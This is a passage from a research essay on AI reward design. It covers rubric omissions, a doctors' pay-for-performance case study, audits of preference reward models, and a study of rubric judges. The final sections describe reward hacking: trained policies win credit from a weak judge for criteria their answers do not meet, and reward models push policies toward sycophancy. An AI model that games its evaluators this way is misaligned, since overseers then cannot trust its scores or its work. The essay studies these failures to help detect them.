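The models so far describe what happens at the end of optimization. A related economic model, by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), covers workers who still care somewhat about unpaid work and have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, is a teacher who is paid according to standardized test scores and therefore spends more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can be better, even though the scores are easy to measure. Similarly, a reward designer can make the overall result worse by strengthening the incentive on a measurable quality, or even by including that quality at all.

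Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt this model to trained AI systems. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities. More effort on a quality produces more of it, but with diminishing returns. People value quality i with weight w_i, and the evaluation covers only K of the qualities, with reward weights r_i. Wang and Huang assume that the trained agent behaves as if it were maximizing a sum with these *effective weights*:

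listed quality: λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i

unlisted quality: (1 − λ)·w_i

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation, rather than what people value, drives the agent's behavior. When λ is near 0, the agent does roughly what people want regardless of the reward, and when λ is near 1, it almost ignores anything unrewarded. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation, but they don't claim that a network contains such a number.

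Under their Proposition 1, if λ is strictly between 0 and 1 and at least one quality is unlisted, the agent puts no more effort into any unlisted quality than people would ideally want, and the total value of its work is below the ideal. If both the ideal and the actual allocation give every quality some effort, each unlisted quality gets strictly less than the ideal amount.

The proof compares each quality's effective weight with its true weight. The ratio is 1 − λ for every unlisted quality and higher for every listed one, because the reward adds to the effective weight of listed qualities. At the agent's optimum, a little more effort would bring the same weighted return on any quality. If an unlisted quality received more effort than in the ideal allocation, keeping the returns equal would require more effort on every other quality too, and the total would exceed the budget.

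Suppose people value three qualities, each with weight 1. The rubric lists two of them, each with reward weight 1, and the output of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it. The listed qualities then have effective weight 1, and the unlisted one has 1 − λ. Because output is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights. At λ = 0.5, the proportions are 1 : 1 : 0.25, so the unlisted quality gets 0.25/2.25, or 11%, of the effort. The table also shows the resulting losses in output.

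| | Effort on the unlisted quality | Loss of unlisted output | Loss of total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 33% | none | none |
| λ = 0.5 | 11% | 42% | 4% |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.5% | 88% | 14% |

At λ = 0.5, the agent would produce 42% less of one of three equally important qualities, but a general rating of its work would drop by only 4%, which is easy to miss.

Fixing a rubric's omissions one at a time also has a side effect in the model, because each added criterion reduces the effort spent on the qualities still missing. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the rubric lists only one of the three qualities, so that each of the other two gets about 1% of the effort. Adding a criterion for the second quality raises the total value considerably, but it halves the effort on the third, to 0.5%.

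A list of criteria that suits a chatbot may omit too much for an AI agent that uses tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality worth checking and that a fixed fraction of pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the agent passed the output of one correctly to the other. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers tends toward zero. Real tools may not interact this widely, however.

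### Where the assumptions may fail

Wang and Huang's model assumes a fixed budget of effort, but a policy in training can learn to write longer responses, reason longer before answering, or get better results from the same length. Any of these could raise the unlisted quality even as its share of that effort shrinks. In the three-quality case, though, returning the unlisted quality to its ideal level would take three times the total effort at λ = 0.5 and 67 times at λ = 0.9.

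Proposition 1 also compares the trained agent with an ideal one rather than with the same agent before training. The trained agent could fall well short of the ideal on an unlisted quality and still do better on it than before training, so the proposition doesn't by itself predict displacement.

The most important assumption is that effort on one quality improves only that quality. But a single sentence often serves several purposes, and reasoning more carefully about a dose can improve both accuracy and coherence. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on listed qualities may also improve correlated unlisted ones, but argue that this weakens the distortion without eliminating it.

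The theorem still holds when effort spent on the listed qualities also improves the unlisted one, but the loss it guarantees can become trivial. Suppose the total budget is one unit of effort, and a quarter of the effort spent on the listed qualities also counts toward the unlisted one. At λ = 0.9, the agent spends nothing directly on the unlisted quality, yet the output of that quality is 0.50, against 0.52 under the ideal allocation. Without the spillover, the figures were 0.07 and 0.58.

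Spillover can also be negative. A rubric that rewards completeness discourages brevity, so the loss is larger than the model predicts. The theorem doesn't give the size or direction of these effects for a real policy, so researchers have to measure them in training experiments.

### Whether a learned score escapes

Wang and Huang claim that their result applies to every alignment method, including reward models trained on human preferences. They anticipate the objection that a reward model can evaluate a whole response without anyone listing its qualities. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback (K = 1), so it controls even less than a list would.

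That reply doesn't work as it stands. A rubric reward is also a single number by the time it reaches the policy. The true total value of a response is a single number too, and training on it would cause no distortion. In Wang and Huang's formula, the distortion depends on which qualities have a positive weight in the reward. A learned preference score is computed from the whole response. If it gives positive weight to every quality that people value, then no quality is unlisted in the model's sense, and Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

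Such a score can still have the wrong weights. Wang and Huang give the example of annotators who struggle to tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing falsehood. A score fitted to their choices gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the policy trained on it becomes sycophantic. Which of the two rewards is better therefore depends partly on whether underweighting a quality is much better than omitting it.

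The four-attribute case suggests that it often is. Suppose a learned score gives revenue and engagement their proper weight but undervalues diversity and well-being. With full optimization, the results are:

| Weight on diversity and well-being | Final utility |
| --- | --- |
| Correct (1) | 20.0 |
| One half | 19.0 |
| One seventh | 16.0 |
| One tenth | 15.5 |
| Zero | 14.1 |

A score that gives the neglected attributes half their proper weight loses only one point out of 20, and one seventh of the proper weight is enough to keep utility from falling below its starting level. So a learned score that gives slight weight to a quality nobody wrote down could preserve much of that quality, even under heavy optimization. This is the best formal argument for learned scores, but it depends on the smooth trade-off in the example, where each attribute becomes steadily harder to increase.

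*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off wrongly. Theorem 6.1 covers cases where the possible attribute levels are bounded. In these cases, there is a reward that includes every attribute but drives utility to η or lower under full optimization if and only if some state on the Pareto frontier has a utility of η or lower. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

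In the four-attribute case, the state with 10 of revenue and nothing else lies on the frontier, with a utility of 10. A reward that covers all four attributes can therefore do worse than the two-attribute reward, which ended at 14.1. But to do that badly, the four-attribute reward would have to put almost all its weight on revenue, which is a large error. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such rewards exist, and that estimating the chance of getting one would require assumptions about which rewards training tends to produce.

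Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a small error in the reward can misalign an agent. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0 per step. From there, it can try to reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step. From the intermediate state it can move to a goal state with a large reward, after which it returns to the common state.

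Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1 because it is a step toward the goal, an error of two points on a scale of about a hundred. Staying there forever now earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns 101/102, or 0.99. The optimal policy therefore changes from completing the cycle to staying in the intermediate state, where its true result is −1 per step, the worst possible.

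Learning from comparisons can cause this kind of error. Someone may pick vegetables over ice cream for their health, even if they dislike the taste. The standard method of fitting a reward to choices assumes that people judge only what each option contains, so it treats the anticipated benefit as a reward in its own right. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that if people judge single steps by where they lead, the reward fitted with unlimited data equals the anticipated future value of each state, up to a constant. In their three-state example, training on this reward leads to the bad policy.

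Written rewards can contain the same mistake, because designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. The medical rubric on sodium bicarbonate gave credit for showing the calculation, which is mostly a means to a correct dose. A reviewer can at least see that line and question its weight. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect trouble mainly where the valuable states are hard to revisit and a worthless but promising-looking state is easy to stay in. Those conditions fit an agent working through a long task better than an assistant writing one reply.

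The same three researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, argue more broadly in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a fixed reward for outcomes tends to produce catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their conditions cover both rewards written by hand and rewards learned from choices, and the remedy they analyze is to limit the agent's capabilities. If they are right, switching between a learned score and a rubric would not solve the problem for such agents.

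### England's family doctors

In 2004, the United Kingdom began what amounts to a large field test of an incomplete list. Its Quality and Outcomes Framework paid family practices for points earned on a published set of indicators. According to NEJM Journal Watch, as much as 25% of family doctors' income depended on 136 indicators of chronic disease management, organization of care and patient experience. The scheme resembled summed rubric scoring, since each item earned points and pay rose with the total. The doctors also did much for the same patients that earned no points, and researchers could look up some of that work in the medical records.

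In *Effects of pay for performance on the quality of primary care* (2009), Campbell and colleagues followed 42 representative practices in England. They collected data in 1998 and 2003, before the scheme, and again in 2005 and 2007. The two earlier measurements let them estimate how quickly care was already improving. They used medical records to score the care of patients with asthma, diabetes or coronary heart disease, and asked patients about access, continuity of care and their dealings with doctors.

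Between 2003 and 2005, quality improved faster than before for asthma and diabetes, but not for heart disease. By 2007, improvement had slowed for all three. Between 2005 and 2007, the quality of care not tied to payments declined for patients with asthma or heart disease. Continuity of care fell right after the scheme began and stayed at the lower level. Patients' reports of access to care and of how doctors treated them personally did not change significantly.

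*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used a larger sample of 148 English practices with about 650,000 patients. The study compared 23 activities that the scheme paid for with 19 that it didn't. For each activity, it projected the trend from the three years ending in early 2003 and compared that projection with what doctors did in the scheme's first three years. In the first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities improved faster than projected. They then leveled off, and by the third year 14 were still above the projection. The unpaid activities showed no overall effect in the first year, but by the third year they were significantly below their projected level.

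The researchers called this harm small. Quality rose substantially between 2001 and 2007 across both groups of activities, so the unpaid activities mostly improved less than they otherwise would have, rather than getting worse. In terms of Wang and Huang's model, the doctors behaved as if λ were low. They kept doing most of the unpaid work even though a quarter of their income was at stake. Professional training and a sense of duty presumably supplied many of the implied terms.

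The scheme covered the whole country at once, so neither study could compare the practices in it with similar English practices outside it. Both relied on earlier trends, and improvement in care the scheme didn't pay for might have slowed anyway. The gains in paid care are also uncertain. Serumaga, Ross-Degnan and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of pay for performance on the management and outcomes of hypertension*, analyzed 470,725 patients with high blood pressure and found no discernible effect of the payments on monitoring, blood pressure control or treatment, or on outcomes such as strokes. Care had already been good or improving. Paying for a list of tasks can thus displace other work without much improving the work on the list.

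PNHP, an American group that campaigns for public health insurance, quotes a later review on its page *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*. The review reports that doctors resented constant reminders of "boxes to be ticked" and that consultations became more biomedical, with less attention to patients' concerns. The patients surveyed by Campbell and colleagues had noticed no significant change in how doctors treated them, so either the change came later, it was too subtle for a questionnaire to detect, or doctors felt it more than patients did.

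The doctors' experience supports the predicted direction of displacement but is much weaker evidence of its size in a language model. The effect could be smaller in a model because a policy can lengthen its answer, whereas a consultation has a fixed length and two minutes on a checklist leave two fewer for everything else. It could also be larger, because reinforcement learning changes the parameters on which a policy's good habits depend, while the payments only supplemented values that doctors already held. The small effect in England is therefore no upper limit for trained models. The doctors also worked from one national list, while a rubric for a single prompt can name what matters in that case, which should leave fewer gaps of the kind the scheme had.

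Developers can reuse the method more easily than the numbers. Campbell and Doran could detect the loss because medical records from before the scheme began included data on care the scheme didn't pay for. A developer will have comparable data on a policy only if someone decides before training which unlisted qualities to measure.

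## Audits of learned preference scores

A learned preference score may reward qualities that nobody wrote down, including some that nobody wanted. To study what a score rewards, researchers alter responses and record how the score changes, search for the responses with the most extreme scores, reconstruct annotators' reasons from their choices, or split the score into parts. An overseer would hope to learn from such an audit what unsuspected faults the score has, whether any others remain, and what to change.

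### Pairs that differ in one feature

A developer who suspects that a reward model gives too much credit for length needs to test it on pairs of responses that differ in length and in little else. Long answers usually contain more information too, so comparing ordinary long and short answers wouldn't show whether the model is rewarding length or information.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to tone that feature down. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four open reward models scored 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

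The reward models favored the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. People favored the lists about as often as the models did, so the higher rate for lists does not show a worse bias. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. They disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%.

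In the flattery pairs, people picked the flattering version about half the time and the reward models picked it nearly as often, but they disagreed on about 41% of the pairs, compared with about 50% if their choices had been unrelated. Bharadwaj and colleagues also had three general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, choose the better response in each pair, and these picked the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing a reward model with a language model that judges whole responses might therefore make this bias worse.

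All four reward models learned from the same public collection of comparisons. In a sample of 2,500, when only one of the two responses used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Training may therefore have turned a slight tendency in the data into a much stronger one in the score.

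This kind of audit gives a developer a fairly specific fix to try, adding comparisons in which the response with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this, with mixed results across the features. The audit's weakness is that someone has to name the feature first. Researchers already suspected all five of these, and a sixth that nobody proposed would go untested, just as a rubric leaves out any criterion that nobody proposes.

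Rewriting also doesn't isolate a feature perfectly. The published example for length expands a sentence about the benefits of exercise partly by adding that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. Someone who preferred the longer version might have liked the extra facts rather than its length. With 100 pairs, a rate near 60% for a single model has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a modest bias can be hard to distinguish from none. The study covered only single questions in English, but flattery may matter more in a long conversation.

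### Every possible one-word answer

An auditor could avoid choosing features in advance by scoring every possible response, which is impossible for paragraphs but feasible for single words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds text, and each vocabulary contained roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

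The rankings differed more than one would expect from models built for the same purpose. One model gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer put "freedom" first and ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The second gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but it also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary.

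Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using a website that had collected 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 Wikipedia topics. Visitors see two topics and choose which they rank higher. The reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the average rank across the reward models was about 6,600th. The site's visitors don't represent the public, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, but neither seems likely to explain a gap that large.

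Christian and colleagues suggest that this came from training for harmlessness. A reward model may learn to penalize the names of minority groups if those names appear mostly in comparisons about hateful text, where annotators reject the response that contains them. The researchers couldn't check this explanation because developers rarely document the training data well. A developer who saw the ranking would know that something was wrong, but would still have to find the comparisons that caused it.

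The search also found patterns that few people would have thought to test for. Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, and some still did after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. Some answers scored well both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst.

Of all the methods, this one comes closest to being complete because it covers every token, but only as an answer to one question. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers and 17 quadrillion three-token answers, so for longer responses Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to push the score up or down. The algorithm finds extreme responses but may miss the most extreme ones, and many of its results were ungrammatical strings that a trained policy might never write.

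Even a complete ranking of tokens does not fully explain the scores. An auditor reads the top and bottom of a list of 128,000 tokens and can easily overlook a word in the middle that should rank much higher. Comparing the ranking with human choices helps, but only for topics that people have ranked. The auditor then has to propose a reason for each odd placement and test it on ordinary prompts, which again requires paired responses.

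### Principles recovered from choices

A reward model learns from comparisons, so auditors can also study the comparisons directly. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to do this by reversing Constitutional AI, in which a language model made choices based on written principles. The inverse method starts with existing choices and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible. A language model proposes candidate principles, and an algorithm groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, tests the ones it kept, and discards those that do poorly.

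The result is a short text of at most n principles that anyone can read. However, different principles can explain the same choices. If longer responses in a dataset are usually more accurate, a principle that favors length will fit the choices nearly as well as one that favors accuracy.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) relied less on a language model to guess the reasons. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network represented each difference using 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. For each feature, the researchers gave a language model five pairs with high values and had it describe what distinguished the responses. They dropped any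 description that didn't predict the feature's values on other pairs.

They then estimated how each feature related to annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. A positive β means that annotators tended to choose the response with more of the feature, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues included length because earlier work had found that it affected choices in many datasets. Without the length term, the audit tends to produce features that mostly reflect length.

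Some features from their audit of seven datasets appear below, with the change in how often a response wins when it has each feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
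| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena's voters disliked refusals more than any other feature. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests and that voters had preferred the unsafe alternative. Others had already noticed that training on the LMArena dataset made models less safe, and the audit identified a likely cause and the comparisons involved. HH-RLHF shows the opposite preference, so a developer who combines the two datasets trains on contradictory choices about safety.

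The result on sustainability shows why the descriptions need interpretation. The examples suggested that annotators rejected environmental advice because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A general dislike of such advice seems less likely, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model fitted to these choices might still learn to penalize the topic when it is relevant.

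This method is good at finding faults nobody named in advance. It also helps developers fix them, because each feature has a value for every pair, so a developer can pull up the comparisons that show it most strongly. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the worst refusal pairs, and the reward model they then trained was much better at recognizing safe responses. They also tested Inverse Constitutional AI, which produced fewer statistically significant preferences and missed the most worrying one in the dataset, the preference against refusals.

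The audit's own list of features is also incomplete. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model. Averaged over the datasets, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They recovered 84% of the improvement available from the embeddings, which implies that only about 80% of the reward model's improvement was available from the embeddings to begin with. Adding more features hardly improved prediction and made the features more redundant and harder to interpret.

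Other omissions don't appear in these figures. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. We can therefore learn little from the audit about whether annotators reward correctness. A dataset also can't reveal a preference unless the paired responses differ in that respect. If both responses are always equally honest, the choices don't show how much annotators value honesty, but the fitted reward model will still score a dishonest response when the policy writes one.

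### Splitting the score into components

Auditors with access to a reward model's internals can try to break its score into parts. In a typical reward model, the last step multiplies each number in an internal representation φ by a weight and adds the results, so r = w · φ. If v₁, v₂, ..., v_d are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the whole space, then

r = Σ (w · v_i)(v_i · φ)

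Each term is one direction's contribution to the score, and the terms add up to exactly r. However, the decomposition doesn't show what each direction represents.

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose directions by applying principal component analysis to the differences between chosen and rejected responses. This technique finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Their two reward models have 2,048 and 4,096 such directions, and they tested the top 100 as separate scores on pairs of responses in which a stated quality, such as humor, decides which response is better.

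In the smaller model, component 9 picked the right response in 96.4% of the humor pairs, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single score fitted to the same data. Choosing the best of 100 components inflates such results. With about 80 pairs per quality, the luckiest of 100 random guessers would be right about 64% of the time, so luck can't explain 96.4%. However, component 9 was also among the best for user-friendliness, so "humor" may be the wrong name for it. It could be detecting an informal tone common to humorous and user-friendly responses.

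Luo and colleagues didn't examine all the components by hand, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences. Their tests also don't measure how much the original score depends on each component. The smaller model's original score was right on only 50.6% of the user-friendliness pairs, about the same as guessing, while component 9 was right on 79.8%. The model's representation contained information about friendliness that had little effect on its score, so an auditor who found component 9 and concluded that the model rewarded friendliness would have been wrong.

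Sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to name, but they produce a great many. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes building one into the reward model. Its features are numbered past 60,000, too many to interpret by hand, so GPT-4o described each one from the texts that activated it. One feature responds to analytical content such as calculations and programming, and another to ethical themes such as privacy and respect. Large sets of rubrics can also be too much for people to read, but a rubric criterion states what the judge should check, while a feature's description is a language model's guess about what activates it.

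The descriptions can also be hard to connect to the preference under study. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten most prominent features in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 model for telling truthful answers from false ones. Four directly concern whether a statement is correct. The others include one for jokes and pranks and one for concluding or summarizing statements. The summary feature might reflect how the test answers were written or reveal a fault in the score, and readers can't tell which from its name.

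Developers can also name dimensions first and then look for matching directions in the embeddings. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options, condensed the reasons into a small set of named dimensions, and found a direction for each. For responses written by language models, the 15 dimensions included conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance. Together they covered 6.2% of the variation between responses. The best possible 15 directions, named or not, would have covered about 43%.

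Much of the variation outside the named dimensions may not matter to anyone choosing a response. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, the named dimensions covered only about 15% of the variation, yet predicted people's choices at least as well as the same number of principal components. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no such experiment on language model responses, so it is unknown how much of people's preference those 15 dimensions capture.

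The experiments also tested whether people could correct the description. After each choice, some participants saw statements of what the model had inferred about their tastes, and could keep or remove them. For moral dilemmas, these edits improved predictions of participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, the edits didn't improve predictions, but participants still clearly preferred the taste profile made with them to the one made without. People can evidently like a readable account of a preference model even when it predicts no better, so an overseer's approval is weak evidence that an audit is accurate.

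### An incomplete description of the score

Most of these audits end with a written list, such as five measured biases, 32 features or a page of principles, and that list can be as incomplete as a rubric. If a rubric leaves out warmth, summed scoring gives warmth no credit, whereas a reward model goes on rewarding warmth that an audit missed, without the overseer knowing. This is good when people want the overlooked quality and bad when it is a bias. A developer who replaces a learned score with the principles recovered from it therefore removes from the reward whatever the audit missed.

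Auditors of a learned score have one advantage over people who review a rubric, because they can test their description of the score against the score itself. If the description predicts only two thirds of what the score predicts, they know that something is missing. A reviewer checking a rubric for omissions can compare it only with what people say they value.

But auditors can't tell from the size of the gap which preferences a description misses. A description could match the score on 99.9% of pairs and still miss a preference that decides one pair in a thousand. If that preference is for helping with a dangerous request, it matters a great deal even though it is rare. The test also covers only responses that already exist, not the new ones a policy will write in training.

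### Planted faults and blind audits

Bharadwaj, Christian, Movva and their colleagues all examined existing models or data. As with audits of rubrics, measuring what share of faults auditors find would require planting faults. In a blind audit, one team trains a model with a fault it has chosen and recorded, and other teams look for the fault without knowing what it is.

The result would depend heavily on what the auditors could access. Testing paired responses and searching over single words require only the ability to score text. Recovering principles requires the comparisons, and splitting the score into components generally requires access to the model's internals. If a team succeeded by finding the fault in the training data, that would be little evidence that a regulator could succeed by only submitting responses and reading the scores.

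Even if auditors found all 20 planted faults, their true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That estimate would also apply only to faults like the planted ones, and overseers may worry most about faults that nobody would think to plant.

A blind audit could also compare the two kinds of reward directly. An experimenter could plant a preference for flattery in a set of rubrics by wording criteria badly, and in a set of comparisons by altering labels. One team could then audit the rubrics while a similar team, given equal time, audits the reward model fitted to the comparisons. The rubric team's test would be harder if the experimenter left something out of the rubrics instead of wording a criterion badly.

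## Audits of rubric judges: whether the written criterion is what gets rewarded

A person can read a criterion, but a neural network decides whether a response meets it. If the judge accepts responses that don't meet the criterion, training rewards something other than what the rubric asks for, and reading the rubric won't reveal this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by training policies with one judge and then having stronger judges apply the same rubrics to the same responses.

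The four main policies started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. Two trained on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 scientific ones, with machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one policy had a weak judge, OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The judge marked each criterion as met or not met with a short explanation, and the training code computed a weighted sum of the marks.

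The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which was used in training. The panel's reward used the same prompts, responses, rubrics and weights as the training reward, so the two rewards could differ only if the verdicts differed.

### Credit for criteria that responses did not meet

Before training, the researchers compared possible judges with the panel's majority vote on the starting model's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria.

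Even with 83% agreement, GPT-4o-mini could give much of its credit by mistake, because the starting model met few criteria, earning only about 0.25 from the panel in medicine. GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected about 7 criteria in 100 and wrongly credited about 10. If the panel accepted 25 in 100, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 18 correctly and 10 incorrectly, so more than a third of its credits would be mistakes. Training then makes these mistakes more common, because the policy earns reward for whatever leads the judge to give credit.

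Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this with an *exploitation rate*, computed every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts per subject. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not accept it at the previous check. The rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel members reject the one with weight 5, the rate is 50%. A rejection by only two members doesn't count. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related measure, the fraction of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge rejects, whether or not the credit is new.

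| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

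Late in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the newly credited criteria, by weight. When the researchers repeated this run with Qwen2.5 policies two and four times as large, the rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at exploiting the judge. As training continues, the policy runs out of criteria that it can easily learn to meet, so mistakes can make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. The rewards are clearer evidence. In medicine, the weak judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy had improved at meeting the rubric, but its gains late in training were only apparent.

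The pattern was the same on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain according to the published scores, although the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the training judge had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three groups, which the earlier blood-thinner question can illustrate.

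In 36.0% of cases, the judge wrongly passed a response that met only part of a compound criterion. For example, if a criterion requires the response to warn about bleeding and describe two signs of it, the judge might pass a response that gives only the warning. Usually the response had met one of two required conditions, and less often it had listed too few items.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge credited something that the response did not state. For example, a criterion might require an instruction to keep taking the blood thinner. The response only advises the person to "talk to your doctor about your medicines", and the judge treats the instruction as implied. This group also includes responses that give a recommendation but omit the reason the criterion requires.

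The remaining 29.4% were loose matches. For example, if a criterion requires a response to say that ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, the judge might accept a remark that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, which is on topic but doesn't tell the reader about the danger.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds, so auditors can look for the same three patterns whichever judge a developer uses. However, GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and its instructions assumed that the training judge was wrong. The percentages describe the panel's objections, some of which may have been mistaken.

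Clearer instructions are unlikely to eliminate the first kind of error, because the judges' prompt already told them to reject a criterion unless the response met every part of it. The only exception was for lists of examples after phrases such as "for example", where the response didn't have to include every item. Splitting compound criteria would prevent the error, but it can also give partial credit where a partly correct answer is unsafe, as when a rubric scores a dose's number, unit and interval separately.

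The judge's instructions determine whether crediting unstated content is an error. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with rubrics that is separate from *Auto-Rubric*, includes a default prompt that lets a response satisfy a criterion implicitly. The advice to talk to a doctor might correctly pass under that prompt and correctly fail under a stricter one. An auditor has to read the judge's prompt as well as the rubric to know which standard applies.

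### Whether the panel is right

Everything so far relies on the panel, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which scores passes and fails separately and averages the two, out of 100. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' about as well. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, so it was also the weaker judge when compared with experts.

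But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, as high as the panel members, so the comparison with experts gives little reason to side with the panel when it rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credits. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected under the strong judge may therefore have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates conservative, which is true in that only unanimous rejections count, but the panel can also be unanimously wrong.

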